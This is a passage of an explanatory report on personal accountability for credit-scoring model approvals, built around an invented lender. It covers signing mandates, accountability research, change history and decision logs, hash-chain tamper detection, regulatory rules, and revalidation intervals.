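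The American rule was introduced in calmer times and required less. For audit reports issued from 31 January 2017, the audit firm must name the lead partner in a publicly searchable form filed with the audit regulator, but the partner doesn't have to sign the report personally. In *What's in a Name?*, Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) examined the rule's first results using difference-in-differences, which compares the change at companies affected by a rule with the change over the same period at similar companies that weren't. Across several comparison groups and measures, they found no consistent evidence that naming partners had changed the quality or price of audits.

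The results may differ because signing a report feels more serious than appearing in a database. However, *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014) found no clear improvement when the Netherlands began to require partners' signatures. American partners may also have had less room to improve, because their regulator already inspected individual audits and investors could already sue. The simplest explanation is that some of the British improvement came from the crisis and would have happened without the signatures.

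In all three countries, the audit firm already knew who had led each audit and could punish a partner for poor work. The rules only made the partner's name known outside the firm. Similarly, if everyone at a lender already knows that Hale approves the models, writing his name in the inventory may not change his behaviour much. Naming one person could matter more if an anonymous committee had been approving them.

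### The retracted finding on signing first

For some years, designers of forms believed they could make people more honest by moving the signature. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) reported that people cheated less if they signed a promise to be truthful before filling in a form instead of afterwards. Two of the three experiments took place in a laboratory. The third used forms on which an American car insurer's customers stated their mileage, which they had a reason to understate because customers who drive more usually pay more. Those who signed at the top apparently reported about 10% more driving than those who signed at the bottom. Several government agencies tried the idea.

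The original researchers later joined others in trying to repeat the result. *Signing at the Beginning Versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports five variations of the experiment with 4,559 people and one close repeat with 1,235. Signing first made no difference in any of them. The researchers also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers had started with very different mileages, which random assignment should have made nearly equal.

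In August 2021 the research blog Data Colada published evidence that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. Customers in the file were as likely to have driven 40,000 miles in the period as 10,000, and none had driven more than 50,000. In real data, most people drive ordinary distances and a few drive much further. The journal retracted the paper the next month.

Both groups in the failed replications signed, and only the position of the signature differed, so the results don't show that signatures are useless. They count against the idea that a lender can improve approvals just by redesigning the form. A line at the top of Hale's screen reading "I promise to review this model carefully" probably wouldn't make him do so. Claims that signing makes people more cautious, such as Lon Fuller's about legal formalities, need better evidence than this paper provided.

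### When accountability improves judgement

Psychologists have studied accountability more broadly by telling people that they will have to justify their decisions. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and found that accountability often fails to improve thinking. People who know what their audience wants tend to adopt that view. People who have already committed to a decision spend their effort defending it. Even extra thought can do harm, for instance when people give weight to irrelevant facts because they want to appear thorough.

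Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will be accountable to an audience that meets five conditions. The lender could try to meet the timing requirement and all five audience conditions.

| Requirement | What it could mean for Hale's approval |
|---|---|
| The person knows in advance that they must answer for the decision | Hale learns before he reads Rao's report that he will have to explain his decision |
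| The audience's views are unknown | The chief executive doesn't tell him that she wants the model launched |
| The audience cares about accuracy | His questioners want to know whether the model is sound, not whether it will raise lending |
| The audience cares about how the person decided | They ask which evidence he weighed and what he doubted |
| The audience is reasonably well informed | At least one of them understands credit models |
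| The audience has a legitimate reason to ask | The questions come from internal audit or the board's risk committee |

An ordinary sign-off can easily fail to meet most of these conditions. If Hale signs in March but isn't told he must justify the approval until a customer complains in September, he will look for reasons why he was right. If he knows that the chief executive has promised investors a launch date, being accountable to her could even make his review worse. The lender would do better to have an informed person question him for half an hour before he signs.

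Most of the experiments in the review used students making judgements with little at stake, so they are a rough guide to how a chief risk officer would behave. Still, the requirements fit the TSB case quite well. Abarca knew he would have to sign, but the statement he signed didn't require him to explain how he had tested SABIS's assurance, and the board didn't have the letter that would have led it to ask.

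*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports an experiment that is more relevant to people who work with models, because it studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Students flew a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that was usually right, but sometimes failed to report a problem that the instruments showed or recommended an action that the instruments contradicted. Students missed fewer of these problems and followed fewer of the wrong recommendations if they had been told they would have to justify either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

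The lender's loan officers are in a similar position when they can see the model's score for an applicant. They may check the score against the rest of the file more often if the lender asks them to explain a sample of their decisions. If they had to account only for how many applications they process, they would have no reason to check more often.

An earlier study suggests that the conduct of experienced staff could be harder to change this way. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, put professional pilots in a flight simulator and told some of them that they would be accountable for their performance, which made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whichever group they were in. A sense of accountability may make pilots careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. If the second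 explanation is right, a lender would gain more by choosing its approvers well than by telling them that they are accountable.

### Defensive paperwork and refusals to sign

Personal liability can also make people protect themselves in ways that harm the firm. Hale could demand so many reports that no regulator could fault him, whether or not he reads them. He could ask Rao to sign a statement that he may rely on her report, and she could ask Novak for a similar one. Many American companies developed such chains under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, with divisional managers certifying their figures to the chief executive. These chains can reveal problems because each signer has a reason to ask questions, but they can also become a yearly exchange of identical letters.

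There are signs of this in Britain. TSB's board received a 972-page memorandum before it approved the move, and outside consultants wrote more than 40 reports during the programme. The executives' signed statements were identical except for Abarca's extra paragraph. Despite all these documents, the board didn't have SABIS's letter. Some firms told HM Treasury that the annual certificates for less senior staff had become a formality, although a minority thought the certificates supported a culture of accountability. Firms have an interest in lighter rules, which is a reason to discount their complaints somewhat.

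Refusals to sign are harder to judge. If Hale refuses because a vendor hasn't finished its tests, the rule is working, but if he refuses every new model because nobody gets fined for keeping an old one, applicants may get worse decisions. Able people may also refuse the job. The British government originally planned to presume senior managers responsible for failures in their area unless they could show otherwise. Mondaq's *Individual accountability the senior managers and beyond* records critics' fears that this would deter some candidates and lead the rest to demand more pay or insurance. The government then moved the burden of proof to the regulator.

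Defenders of personal liability reply that much of this fear is of being punished for bad outcomes, and that a duty to take reasonable steps should protect a manager who checked properly and was unlucky. Some experiments support judging people on how they make decisions. In *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992), students learned that an investment they had chosen was failing. Those who expected to be judged on how they made decisions put less new money into it than those who expected to be judged on results. Hale might likewise find it easier to withdraw version 3.2 if admitting a mistake didn't count against him.

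This reply is only partly convincing. Regulators usually investigate after something has gone wrong, and steps that looked reasonable at the time can look careless once the failure is known. A duty about process also creates paperwork, because managers must be able to prove later which steps they took. The PRA's criticism of Abarca at least suggests that producing more paperwork doesn't protect a manager. He would have been in a stronger position with one updated letter and a record of the questions he had asked about it.

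Judging people only on process can also hold back their performance. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to be held accountable for their accuracy, their reasoning, or both. Those judged on accuracy made better predictions than those judged on reasoning, and the gap grew over time, but those judged on reasoning shared more useful knowledge. Forecasters judged on both were more accurate than those judged only on reasoning and shared more knowledge than those judged only on accuracy.

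Forecasters learn quickly whether they were right, while Hale may wait a year or more to find out how borrowers repaid. The lender could still base any discipline on what he asked and knew when he signed, and separately track how the models he approved performed, so that he learns from the results without fearing each one.

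## How a change history log ties a decision to a person

On 4 September 2026 the lender's model refuses an application for a personal loan, and the applicant asks who was responsible for the decision. Martin Hale signed for version 3.2 in March, but the lender changed the model in June, so his signature may not cover the version that refused the loan. The lender needs two logs to find out. Its decision log records each output and the model version that produced it. Its change history log records what staff altered in the model, when, why and with whose approval.

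People write most of the change history log, which may gain only a few entries a year, while software writes the decision log and may add thousands of entries a week.

The lender needs both logs to tie the refusal to a person. The decision log records that version 3.3 produced the refusal, but only the change history log records who approved that version. With the change history log alone, the lender would have to guess from the date that version 3.3 decided the case, and the guess could be wrong. The lender might have been testing version 3.3 on a tenth of its applications, gone back to version 3.2 for a week after a fault, or had a server that missed the update.

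### What a change entry contains

By June 2026, loans from early 2025 had run for a year. Borrowers who had recently missed a payment were falling behind more often than version 3.2 predicted, so Pavel Novak gave recent missed payments more weight. The lender's entry for his change looks like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | 3.3 replaces 3.2 |
| Change | More weight on payments missed in the past 12 months |
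| Reason | Borrowers with a recent missed payment fell behind more often than version 3.2 predicted |
| Tests | On 1,200 loans to such borrowers that Novak had not used, version 3.2 predicted that 72 would fall behind and version 3.3 predicted 98; 101 did |
| Class of change | Material |
| Author | Pavel Novak, 8 June 2026 |
| Reviewer | Anita Rao, 15 June 2026, 16:30 |
| Approver | Martin Hale, 17 June 2026, 10:05; same uses and conditions as on 12 March |
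| Release | 22 June 2026, 06:00 |

The release needs its own field because the lender approved the change five days before launching it. Version 3.2 stayed in use until the morning of 22 June, so a refusal on 19 June would trace back to the March approval. An auditor can also search the log for releases that came before their approvals. OSFI expects a firm to obtain approval before it implements a change, so each such release would breach good practice even if Hale signed the next day.

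The reason for a change matters because the same change can have a good or a bad motive. A developer who lowers the weight on missed payments might be correcting an error or helping the sales team reach a target. OSFI wants firms to state why they need a modification.

The model inventory can't replace a change history log, because an inventory can be up to date and still have no history. OSFI's minimum list has one field each for the version, the reviewer and the approver, so when staff enter the details of version 3.3 they may overwrite those of version 3.2. American guidance is looser still. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the full text of SR 26-2, doesn't mention a change log, only documentation that can help a bank track recommendations, responses and exceptions.

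### Tracing the September refusal

The lender starts from the applicant's entry in the decision log.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Application | PL-48213, unsecured personal loan |
| Time | 4 September 2026, 14:22 |
| Model and version | CS-014, version 3.3 |
| Main inputs | Income 31,000; debts 9,500; one payment missed in the past 12 months; three years of credit history |
| Estimate and cut-off | 7.8%, against a cut-off of 7% |
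| Outcome | Refused automatically |

The version number leads to the June entry in the change history log, where Rao signed as reviewer and Hale as approver. Hale's June approval only refers to the uses and conditions in his 12 March statement, so the lender has to find that statement too. In it, he allowed the model to decide applications for unsecured personal loans until 12 March 2027, except those from people with under a year of credit history. This applicant wanted an unsecured personal loan and had three years of credit history, so version 3.3 was allowed to decide the application.

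The lender can also run the same inputs through version 3.2. Suppose the older version gives 6.4%, below the 7% cut-off. The applicant would then have got the loan in May but was refused because of the June change. Any complaint should focus on whether Novak, Rao and Hale were right to put more weight on missed payments. If version 3.2 had also given more than 7%, the complaint should focus more on the March review.

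This comparison works only if the lender has kept version 3.2, as OSFI expects firms to do with retired models for a set period. The decision log must also contain the exact inputs the model received, because some of the figures might have changed if the lender requested the applicant's credit bureau record again in October.

In a non-binding guide to the EU's AI Act, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), writes that such logs usually include a unique identifier, the time, the inputs and their source, the output, and the model's version and settings. The settings belong in the log because a new cut-off can cause a refusal without changing the version number.

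From the change history, the lender can name three people and describe what each of them did. None of them looked at this applicant, but they chose the rule that led to the refusal. In an automatic refusal, that choice is the closest thing to a human decision.

### When somebody calls the change minor

Many firms let developers release small changes without a second person, because a committee review would be excessive for something like a spelling correction. Suppose the lender had such a policy and Novak classed the June change as minor because he altered only one weight. The entry might then read "3.3, minor recalibration, P. Novak, 22 June". It would list no test, reviewer or approver, so the refusal could be traced no further than Novak's entry. Hale could truthfully say he never approved the version that refused the applicant.

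The most important decision in that case was to class the change as "minor", and the person who wanted to release it made that decision alone. A lender can require a second person to agree to the class of every change, which takes a few minutes. It can also measure the effect of a change instead of relying on judgement. Before the release, Novak could run 10,000 recent applications through both versions. Suppose version 3.3 refuses 310 people whom version 3.2 accepted, and accepts 40 whom version 3.2 refused. The change alters 350 outcomes, or 3.5%. If the lender's policy treats anything above 1% as material, Novak cannot class the change as "minor".

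The lender should count every changed outcome, not just compare refusal rates. If 300 applicants had moved from approval to refusal and another 300 from refusal to approval, the refusal rate would have stayed the same even though 600 people got a different answer.

OSFI leaves firms to write their own criteria for material modifications, but it lists changes to a model's parameters among the events that should prompt a review. A weight is a parameter, so a Canadian lender would struggle to defend releasing version 3.3 without any review. The AI Act uses a narrower concept, the "substantial modification". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, this is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Novak's new weight might well be material to the lender without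 being a substantial modification under the Act.

### Detecting edits to the log

The log is of little use in a dispute if somebody could have rewritten it. Most logging software adds entries and never alters them, but this restrains only people who use the software. Buta points out in *What 21 CFR Part 11 §11.10(e) Actually Requires of an Audit Trail*, a blog post for a pharmaceutical engineering society, that a database administrator can edit or delete a row directly. Anyone who steals the administrator's password can do the same, and an ordinary log cannot detect the change.

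Suppose Hale approved version 3.3 on 24 June, two days after its release, and somebody at the lender wants the log to show 17 June. A hash chain makes the date harder to falsify. With each entry, the software stores a hash, a fixed-length number calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash.

A toy hash chain needs only arithmetic. Each entry's date becomes a number, such as 1203 for 12 March. The entry's hash is the remainder when that number plus five times the previous hash is divided by 97. The first entry has no predecessor, so its previous hash counts as 0.

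| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March: approval of version 3.2 | 1203 + 5 × 0 = 1203 | 39 |
| 24 June: approval of version 3.3 | 2406 + 5 × 39 = 2601 | 79 |
| 10 August: correction to the user instructions | 1008 + 5 × 79 = 1403 | 45 |

If somebody changes 24 June to 17 June, the second calculation becomes 1706 + 195 = 1901, which leaves a remainder of 58. The log still has 79, so a check fails at that entry. If the forger also replaces the 79 with 58, the check fails at the August entry instead, because 1008 + 5 × 58 = 1298 leaves 37 and the log has 45. To get past the check, the forger has to recalculate every hash from the false entry to the end of the log.

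An administrator with full control of the database can do this in seconds. The hashes would then be 39, 58 and 37, each correct for its entry. Buta's claim that a chain lets a firm prove mathematically that nobody has modified its entries is true only if the firm keeps a copy of the latest hash somewhere the forger can't reach.

An outside timestamp provides that copy. If the lender had sent the hash 45 to a time-stamping service on 31 August, the service would have returned a signed receipt showing that 45 existed on that date. The forged chain has 37 in the same place, so anyone comparing it with the receipt could see that somebody had rewritten the log. The service receives only a number, so the lender reveals nothing about its model or staff.

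The administrator can still rewrite entries added since the last timestamp. Buta suggests either storing the latest hash with an outside service or signing it every day with a key the firm keeps offline. With daily timestamps, a forger has less than a day to rewrite an entry. He thinks most drug makers don't yet need this but that regulators increasingly expect it for high-risk records, such as clinical trial data.

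Buta also describes practical problems that can make a sound chain useless. The software has to write entries in one fixed format, because "17 June 2026" and "2026-06-17" produce different hashes and would set off a false alarm. If two servers add an entry at the same moment, both may build on the same previous hash and break the chain. A firm that already has years of unchained entries shouldn't hash them retroactively, since whoever does so could alter the entries first. He advises recording the date the chain begins and vouching only for what follows. Somebody also has to run the check, preferably every night, because tampering goes undetected until they do.

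A chain cannot show that an entry was true, or that nobody left one out. If Rao recorded a test she never ran, the chain would protect that record just as it would a true one. If Novak released a new version without making an entry, a check would find no gap.

The decision log can help the lender find missing entries in the change history. If the scoring software calculates the model file's hash each time it loads the file, and records that hash with each decision, the lender can look for decisions whose hash matches no change entry. Those decisions came from a model that somebody released without logging it. A version label wouldn't be reliable enough for this, because Novak could alter the file and leave the label at 3.3.

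### What Part 11 and the AI Act require

The Food and Drug Administration's Part 11 covers changes to electronic records as well as signatures on them. Under eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems*, a company must use "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails" that record when operators create, modify or delete a record. A change must not obscure what the record contained before. The company must keep the trail at least as long as the record and let the agency inspect and copy it. A separate trail must show, in order, how staff developed and modified the computer system's documentation.

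Zwetkow (2015), in *Understanding Audit Trail Requirements in Electronic GxP Systems*, quotes the agency's view that an audit trail should generally cover actions "important enough to memorialize in the electronic record itself". These are mostly the actions that staff would have written down on paper, not every keystroke. The audit-trail provision doesn't require a reason for each change, so a company could comply with its wording and still be unable to explain why an operator altered a figure.

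Buta accepts that the rule doesn't explicitly require a hash chain, but he argues that an ordinary log isn't "secure" in the sense the rule intends. His reading is stricter than the text. The same section requires companies to limit who can use the system and who can alter a record, so a company could reasonably reply that tight control over its administrators makes its log secure. It would have a harder time explaining to an inspector how it would detect tampering by an administrator.

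The AI Act mostly concerns the decision log. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system after its release and its operation. The Act doesn't list the fields a credit-scoring log must contain. A lender could log the time and outcome of each application but not the model's version number, and then be unable to trace a refusal to the approval of that version.

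Article 12 is much more specific about remote biometric identification. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to log at least:

- when each use began and ended
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

The last of these accompanies the Act's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match. If a match turns out to be wrong, the log should identify both of them. This trail is much shorter than the lender's because it leads directly to people who looked at the case. The log still can't show whether they looked independently or one accepted the other's answer.

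Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Companies that use someone else's high-risk system have the same duty under the European Commission's *Article 26*. Six months is short for a loan. If the lender deleted the September entry on 4 March 2027, it could not answer an applicant who complained that April, even though the change history was intact. Financial firms must keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires, under a separate rule set out on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

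Keeping every input for many years is a privacy risk, because the decision log is full of personal information. AESIA advises firms to keep records for an appropriate period and then delete them securely. A lender could delete the inputs sooner than the version number and the outcome. It would still know who had approved the version, but it could no longer run the case through an older version. The change history log contains little about customers, so there is much less reason to delete it.

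### Approving a range of changes in advance

The lender's trail depends on Hale signing each new version. This works for two or three versions a year but becomes a burden if the model needs frequent updates. American regulators faced the same difficulty with medical devices that use AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the Food and Drug Administration assesses a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A manufacturer that changes the device later generally has to make another submission.

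In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The agency's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the manufacturer describe the changes it intends to make, set out how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their likely effects. The agency reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without asking the agency again.

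The plan for a hypothetical device that flags possible strokes on brain scans might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on scans from more hospitals and release the new version if it still finds at least 92% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. If the plan covers only adults, the manufacturer can't rely on it to start using the device on children, however well the new version performs. The guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

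RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues examined devices from 2023 to 2025 and found that most manufacturers weren't using predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). The researchers call this a missed opportunity. It may be too early to judge, since the FDA issued its final guidance on these plans only in December 2024, near the end of the study period.

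A lender could borrow the idea. Hale might have signed a plan in March that let Novak update the weights every quarter, as long as no update altered more than 1% of outcomes or made the model less accurate on a fixed set of past loans. Each update would still get an entry in the change history log, with the test results and a reference to the plan. Someone tracing a refusal could then follow the entry to the plan, and the plan to Hale. Novak's June change, which altered 3.5% of outcomes, would have fallen outside the plan and needed Hale's separate approval.

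Under such a plan, Hale is accountable for versions he has never seen. That seems acceptable if the limits are numbers someone else can check, and if Rao or her software confirms that each update stayed within them. If the plan simply allowed "routine improvements", Novak would have to decide which changes his boss had agreed to.

### Models that keep learning

Some models adjust themselves as new data arrive. If the lender's model updated its weights every night from that day's repayments, nobody could sign for each new version. When firms raised this problem with OSFI, Canada's financial supervisor, it replied that they should set internal criteria for deciding when a self-learning model has materially changed.

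The lender should compare each new version with the last one that somebody reviewed, and have the software stop updating when the difference reaches a set limit, such as 1% of outcomes. Suppose each night's update alters 0.1% of outcomes. If the lender compares each version only with the previous night's, the difference will never reach 1%, but after 30 nights as many as 3% of applicants could be getting a different answer from the one the version Rao tested would have given them.

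The firm also needs to save a copy of the model every night and record in the decision log which copy decided each application. Otherwise the version that refused someone in September may no longer exist by October. The Financial Stability Board says that firms monitor models of this kind more often and more intensively, develop new tests and bias checks where necessary, and tell affected staff about updates.

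A nightly update has no human author, so the change history log has to record instead who approved the limits and who was supposed to be watching when the model reached them.

### Suppliers who change the model without notice

A lender that buys its scoring model may send applications to the supplier's computers and get estimates back. The supplier can then change the model overnight while the lender's log still shows the old version number. Firms asked Canada's supervisor, OSFI, for a grace period to validate such updates after they went live, since they often can't control the timing. OSFI declined to add one. A firm may still have an exceptions policy that lets it use a model for limited and specific purposes before validation is complete.

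This is strict, but with a grace period, customers would have received decisions from a model nobody at the lender had tested. The better remedy is usually in the contract. According to the Financial Stability Board, some large banks require suppliers to notify them of changes, and they also check the suppliers' release notes for new AI features they haven't approved. The lender could also ask for the right to stay on the old version for, say, 90 days to give Rao time to test the new one.

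None of this reveals a change that the supplier fails to mention. To detect one, the lender could write 200 fictional applications and send the same set to the model every morning. If the model normally gives the same answer to the same application, a different answer means something has changed. The lender wouldn't know what, but it could automatically stop using the model until the supplier explained.

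Data suppliers can cause similar trouble. If the credit bureau starts counting a payment as missed after 15 days instead of 30, many applicants will suddenly appear to have missed payments, and version 3.3 will refuse more of them even though its file hasn't changed. The fictional applications won't reveal this because their inputs don't come from the bureau, but a daily count of applicants with missed payments probably would. OSFI lists altered data definitions among the events that should prompt a review, so the lender should record the bureau's change as a separate entry in the change history log.

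### When the use changes and the model does not

Hale approved version 3.3 only for unsecured personal loans, but Joan Keller's department might start using it in July to decide car loan applications. Borrowers may repay car loans differently, since they need the car to get to work and the lender can take it back. The model itself would be unchanged, so its hash and version number would still match and the change history log would have no new entry.

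The Federal Reserve says that before extending a model beyond its original purpose, a bank should consider further analysis of the new use and its limits and check whether existing controls are adequate. OSFI wants firms to record changes of use in the inventory and revisit the model's risk rating if the change is material. Under the AI Act, a change that modifies a system's intended purpose can count as a substantial modification, even if the system still complies with the Act.

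The decision log is the best place to catch this, if it records each decision's purpose. The lender could compare those purposes with the approved uses once a month and find the car loans. A safer option is for the software to refuse any request whose purpose isn't on Hale's list. Keller would then have to ask for approval, and the new use would get an entry with a reason, a reviewer and an approver like any other change.

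Gradual shifts are harder to catch because every decision stays within the approved wording. Suppose the lender advertises to recent graduates in August. They apply for unsecured personal loans, and most have a little over a year of credit history, so the lender is allowed to use the model to decide their cases. But few people like them appear in the data from 2019 to 2024, so Rao's tests provide little evidence of how well the model works for them. To notice this, the lender has to compare the ages, incomes and credit histories in the decision log with those in the data Novak used.

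A model's use can also shift through habit. Loan officers are supposed to decide applications from people with under a year of credit history. If the officers can see the model's estimate and start to follow it, the estimate in effect determines the outcome in cases where Hale ruled out using the model. A loan officer would still be listed in the decision log each time. The lender could check for this by counting how often the officers' decisions match the model's. If they match 99% of the time for applicants on whom the model is barely better than guessing, the officers have probably stopped deciding for themselves. Hiding the estimate from them would be a simple fix, and that change also belongs in the change history log.

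## How revalidation dates limit the life of an approval

Martin Hale's digital signature on version 3.3 will still pass its check in 2036 if nobody alters the file. By then the lender's customers, the economy and the way staff use the model may all be different, so the approval has an end date to make sure somebody looks at the model again. Hale approved version 3.2 until 12 March 2027, and his June approval of version 3.3 kept that date. After that date, the lender no longer has his permission to use either version.

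### How models decline after approval

A model can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* reports a test of a model that predicts severe tooth loss. The researchers built it on the 2016 round of a large American health survey and applied it unchanged to later rounds up to 2024. It remained good at ranking people by risk. Its AUC, the chance that it gave a higher estimate to a random person with severe tooth loss than to a random person without it, fell only from 0.864 to 0.850. Its estimates, however, became too high. In 2016 the number of cases almost exactly matched the number predicted, but by 2024 there were only 79% as many cases as predicted.

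The second problem matters more to a lender with a fixed cut-off. If version 3.3 came to overestimate every applicant's risk by the same proportion, someone with an estimate of 8.5% would have a real risk of about 6.7%. The lender would refuse them even though it accepts risks of up to 7%. If Anita Rao checked only whether riskier applicants still got higher estimates, she would miss this error.

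A model's performance can also decline unevenly. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, researchers trained a model on data from emergency patients in 2016 and 2017, then tested it on six later years. It still ranked patients well, but its bed forecasts, almost exact on the original data, were off by an average of about seven beds a day. Most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022. Retraining every six months helped, but retraining every three months did not improve the ranking further.

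Retraining doesn't always stop a model's performance from declining. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tracks fraud detectors over four successive periods, using a score that rewards catching fraud and penalises false alarms. The unchanged detector's score fell from 0.27 to 0.20, and the best retrained detector's fell from 0.30 to 0.22. A lender therefore shouldn't assume that a recently retrained model can skip review.

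All three studies ran models on stored data instead of following them in daily use, and none was about lending. *PDx* (2025), a paper on default models for digital lenders, lists decline over time among the subjects that credit-scoring research has not properly explored. The evidence justifies reviewing a scoring model again, but it doesn't show whether the lender should wait six months or two years.

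### From the review date to a new decision

The interval usually depends on the model's risk rating. OSFI and the Prudential Regulation Authority both want riskier models reviewed more often, but neither specifies an interval. The invented lender chose 12 months for models rated high, 24 for medium and 36 for low.

Rao's review of version 3.3 in June covered only the new weight on missed payments, so the lender was right to leave the March date unchanged. If every small change reset the revalidation date, a model that Pavel Novak adjusted twice a year would never be due for a full review.

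The first review ran from 19 January to 5 March, and Hale took another week to decide. The lender's inventory therefore sends a reminder in early December, three months ahead. It goes to Joan Keller as well as Rao, because Keller's department has to supply the loan records. Some firms have to rely on people to remember. Deloitte's *Scaling model risk management to facilitate responsible growth leveraging advanced technology* (2025) surveyed 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa and found that 24% used Excel as their model risk tool.

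The PRA expects most revalidations to be less detailed than the original validation. The reviewer asks whether the model has worked as intended and whether the earlier findings still hold. Rao would return to the model's weakness on short credit histories and check that loan officers actually decide those cases. She would also compare the past year's applicants with the people in Novak's data.

On 12 March 2027, Rao won't yet be able to test the model's main prediction on the loans it approved. The model estimates whether borrowers will fall behind within 12 months, and version 3.2 went live on 16 March 2026, so none of its loans will have run for a full year. Rao can use payments missed in the first six months as an early sign, or run version 3.3 on loans from 2025 that Novak didn't use. The first loans that version 3.3 approved will reach a year in late June 2027, so she should schedule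 a separate check that summer instead of waiting for March 2028.

Hale then has to renew the approval, restrict it or retire the model. Renewal needs a new statement as well as a new date, because the old statement describes tests on old data. OSFI treats continued use as a decision for the approver, just like first use.

A restriction makes sense if the model has failed for one group. If recent graduates are falling behind on their loans much more often than predicted, for example, Hale could send their applications to loan officers and renew the model for everyone else. If he retires the model, OSFI advises warning everybody who relies on it, keeping the old version as a fallback or for comparison, and watching for effects elsewhere, such as in the lender's forecast of next year's losses, which may use the scores.

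### How long a fault goes unnoticed

The interval between reviews and the quality of each review both affect how long a fault lasts. Suppose the lender reviews a model every *T* months and each review has a probability *d* of finding any fault that is present. If a fault arises at a random time, the next review is an average of *T*/2 months away. Each review that misses the fault adds another *T* months.

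If *d* is 0.8, the next review misses 20 out of 100 faults, the one after that misses 4 of those 20, and so on. The misses add up to 25 per 100 faults, or 0.25 per fault, which is (1 − *d*)/*d*. The mean time a fault goes unnoticed is therefore:

*T*/2 + *T*(1 − *d*)/*d* = *T*(1/*d* − 1/2)

With yearly reviews, this comes to 6 + 3 = 9 months.

| Months between reviews | Chance that a review finds the fault | Mean months unnoticed |
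|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.8 | 9 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 18 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 2.8 |

A lender whose yearly reviews find half of all faults can halve the average time to find a fault, to nine months, either by reviewing twice as often or by raising the detection rate to 80%. Reviewing twice as often with the same staff may not help, because each review gets less time. If switching from yearly to half-yearly reviews lowered the detection rate from 80% to 50%, the lender would still take nine months on average to find a fault.

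The last row is monthly monitoring, in which software compares predictions with results and a person reads the report. Each check is much weaker than a full review, but there are twelve a year.

The formula assumes that reviews happen on time, that faults last until somebody finds them, and that faults are equally likely to arise at any point between reviews. But many faults are introduced by a change. A fault introduced with version 3.3 on 22 June would remain until the March review almost nine months later, which is longer than the average of six months.

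The formula also assumes that every review has the same chance of finding a fault, however many earlier reviews missed it. This is the least realistic assumption, because a reviewer who repeats the same tests will probably miss the same faults, and two reviewers with similar training may also miss the same ones.

Suppose Rao's tests detect half of the fault types 90% of the time and the other half only 10% of the time. Her average detection rate is 50%, so with yearly reviews the formula says faults last 18 months on average. But the easy faults last about 7 months on average and the hard ones 114, so the true mean is about 61 months. If her tests could never reveal some faults, those faults would last until the lender replaced the model or somebody found them another way.

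Monthly monitoring has this weakness to a greater degree, because the software repeats the same calculation every time. The 2.8-month figure applies only to faults that show up in what the software measures. To catch other faults, the lender needs to vary the review. It could bring in a different reviewer every second year, or require Rao to include at least one test she has never run on this model.

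### What the rules say about timing

Under SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve wanted banks to review each model at least once a year. According to the 2011 text, which the FDIC (2024) reproduces, this review "could simply affirm previous validation work". The agencies also called it good practice to fully validate every model at "some fixed interval", but didn't specify how long that should be.

Many people confused annual reviews with validations. *Model validators squeezed by stress test deadlines*, an older article from the trade publication Risk.net, described SR 11-7 as requiring both every year. In October 2025 the OCC acknowledged that even small banks with simple models had been doing a full validation every year or had set up their own modelling teams. According to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners had long treated the guidance as if it were law, so the banks' caution is understandable.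 The OCC told banks with up to $30 billion in assets that they didn't have to validate annually, and that it wouldn't criticise them solely for a frequency they had reasonably chosen.

Six months later, SR 26-2 went further and dropped the yearly review. The Federal Reserve now says the timing and frequency of validation vary with a model's purpose and method, how often and how much it changes, data limits and other practical constraints.

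| Guidance | Scheduled reviews | Events that prompt action |
|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (US, until April 2026) | A review at least once a year; full validation at "some fixed interval" | Material changes; results consistently outside the accepted range |
| SR 26-2 (US, since April 2026) | No set interval | Performance that differs meaningfully from expectations |
| SS1/23 (UK) | Regular revalidation, more often for higher-tier models | Material changes; breaches of performance limits |
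| E-23 (Canada, from May 2027) | Periodic reviews based on risk, with the next date in the inventory | Modifications; breaches of performance limits; significant changes in data |

If the invented lender is a large American bank, it chose its March 2027 date when supervisors still expected a yearly review. It could now move the date without departing from the guidance, but it would still need Hale's agreement because the limit is also in his approval statement.

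### Fixed dates and triggers

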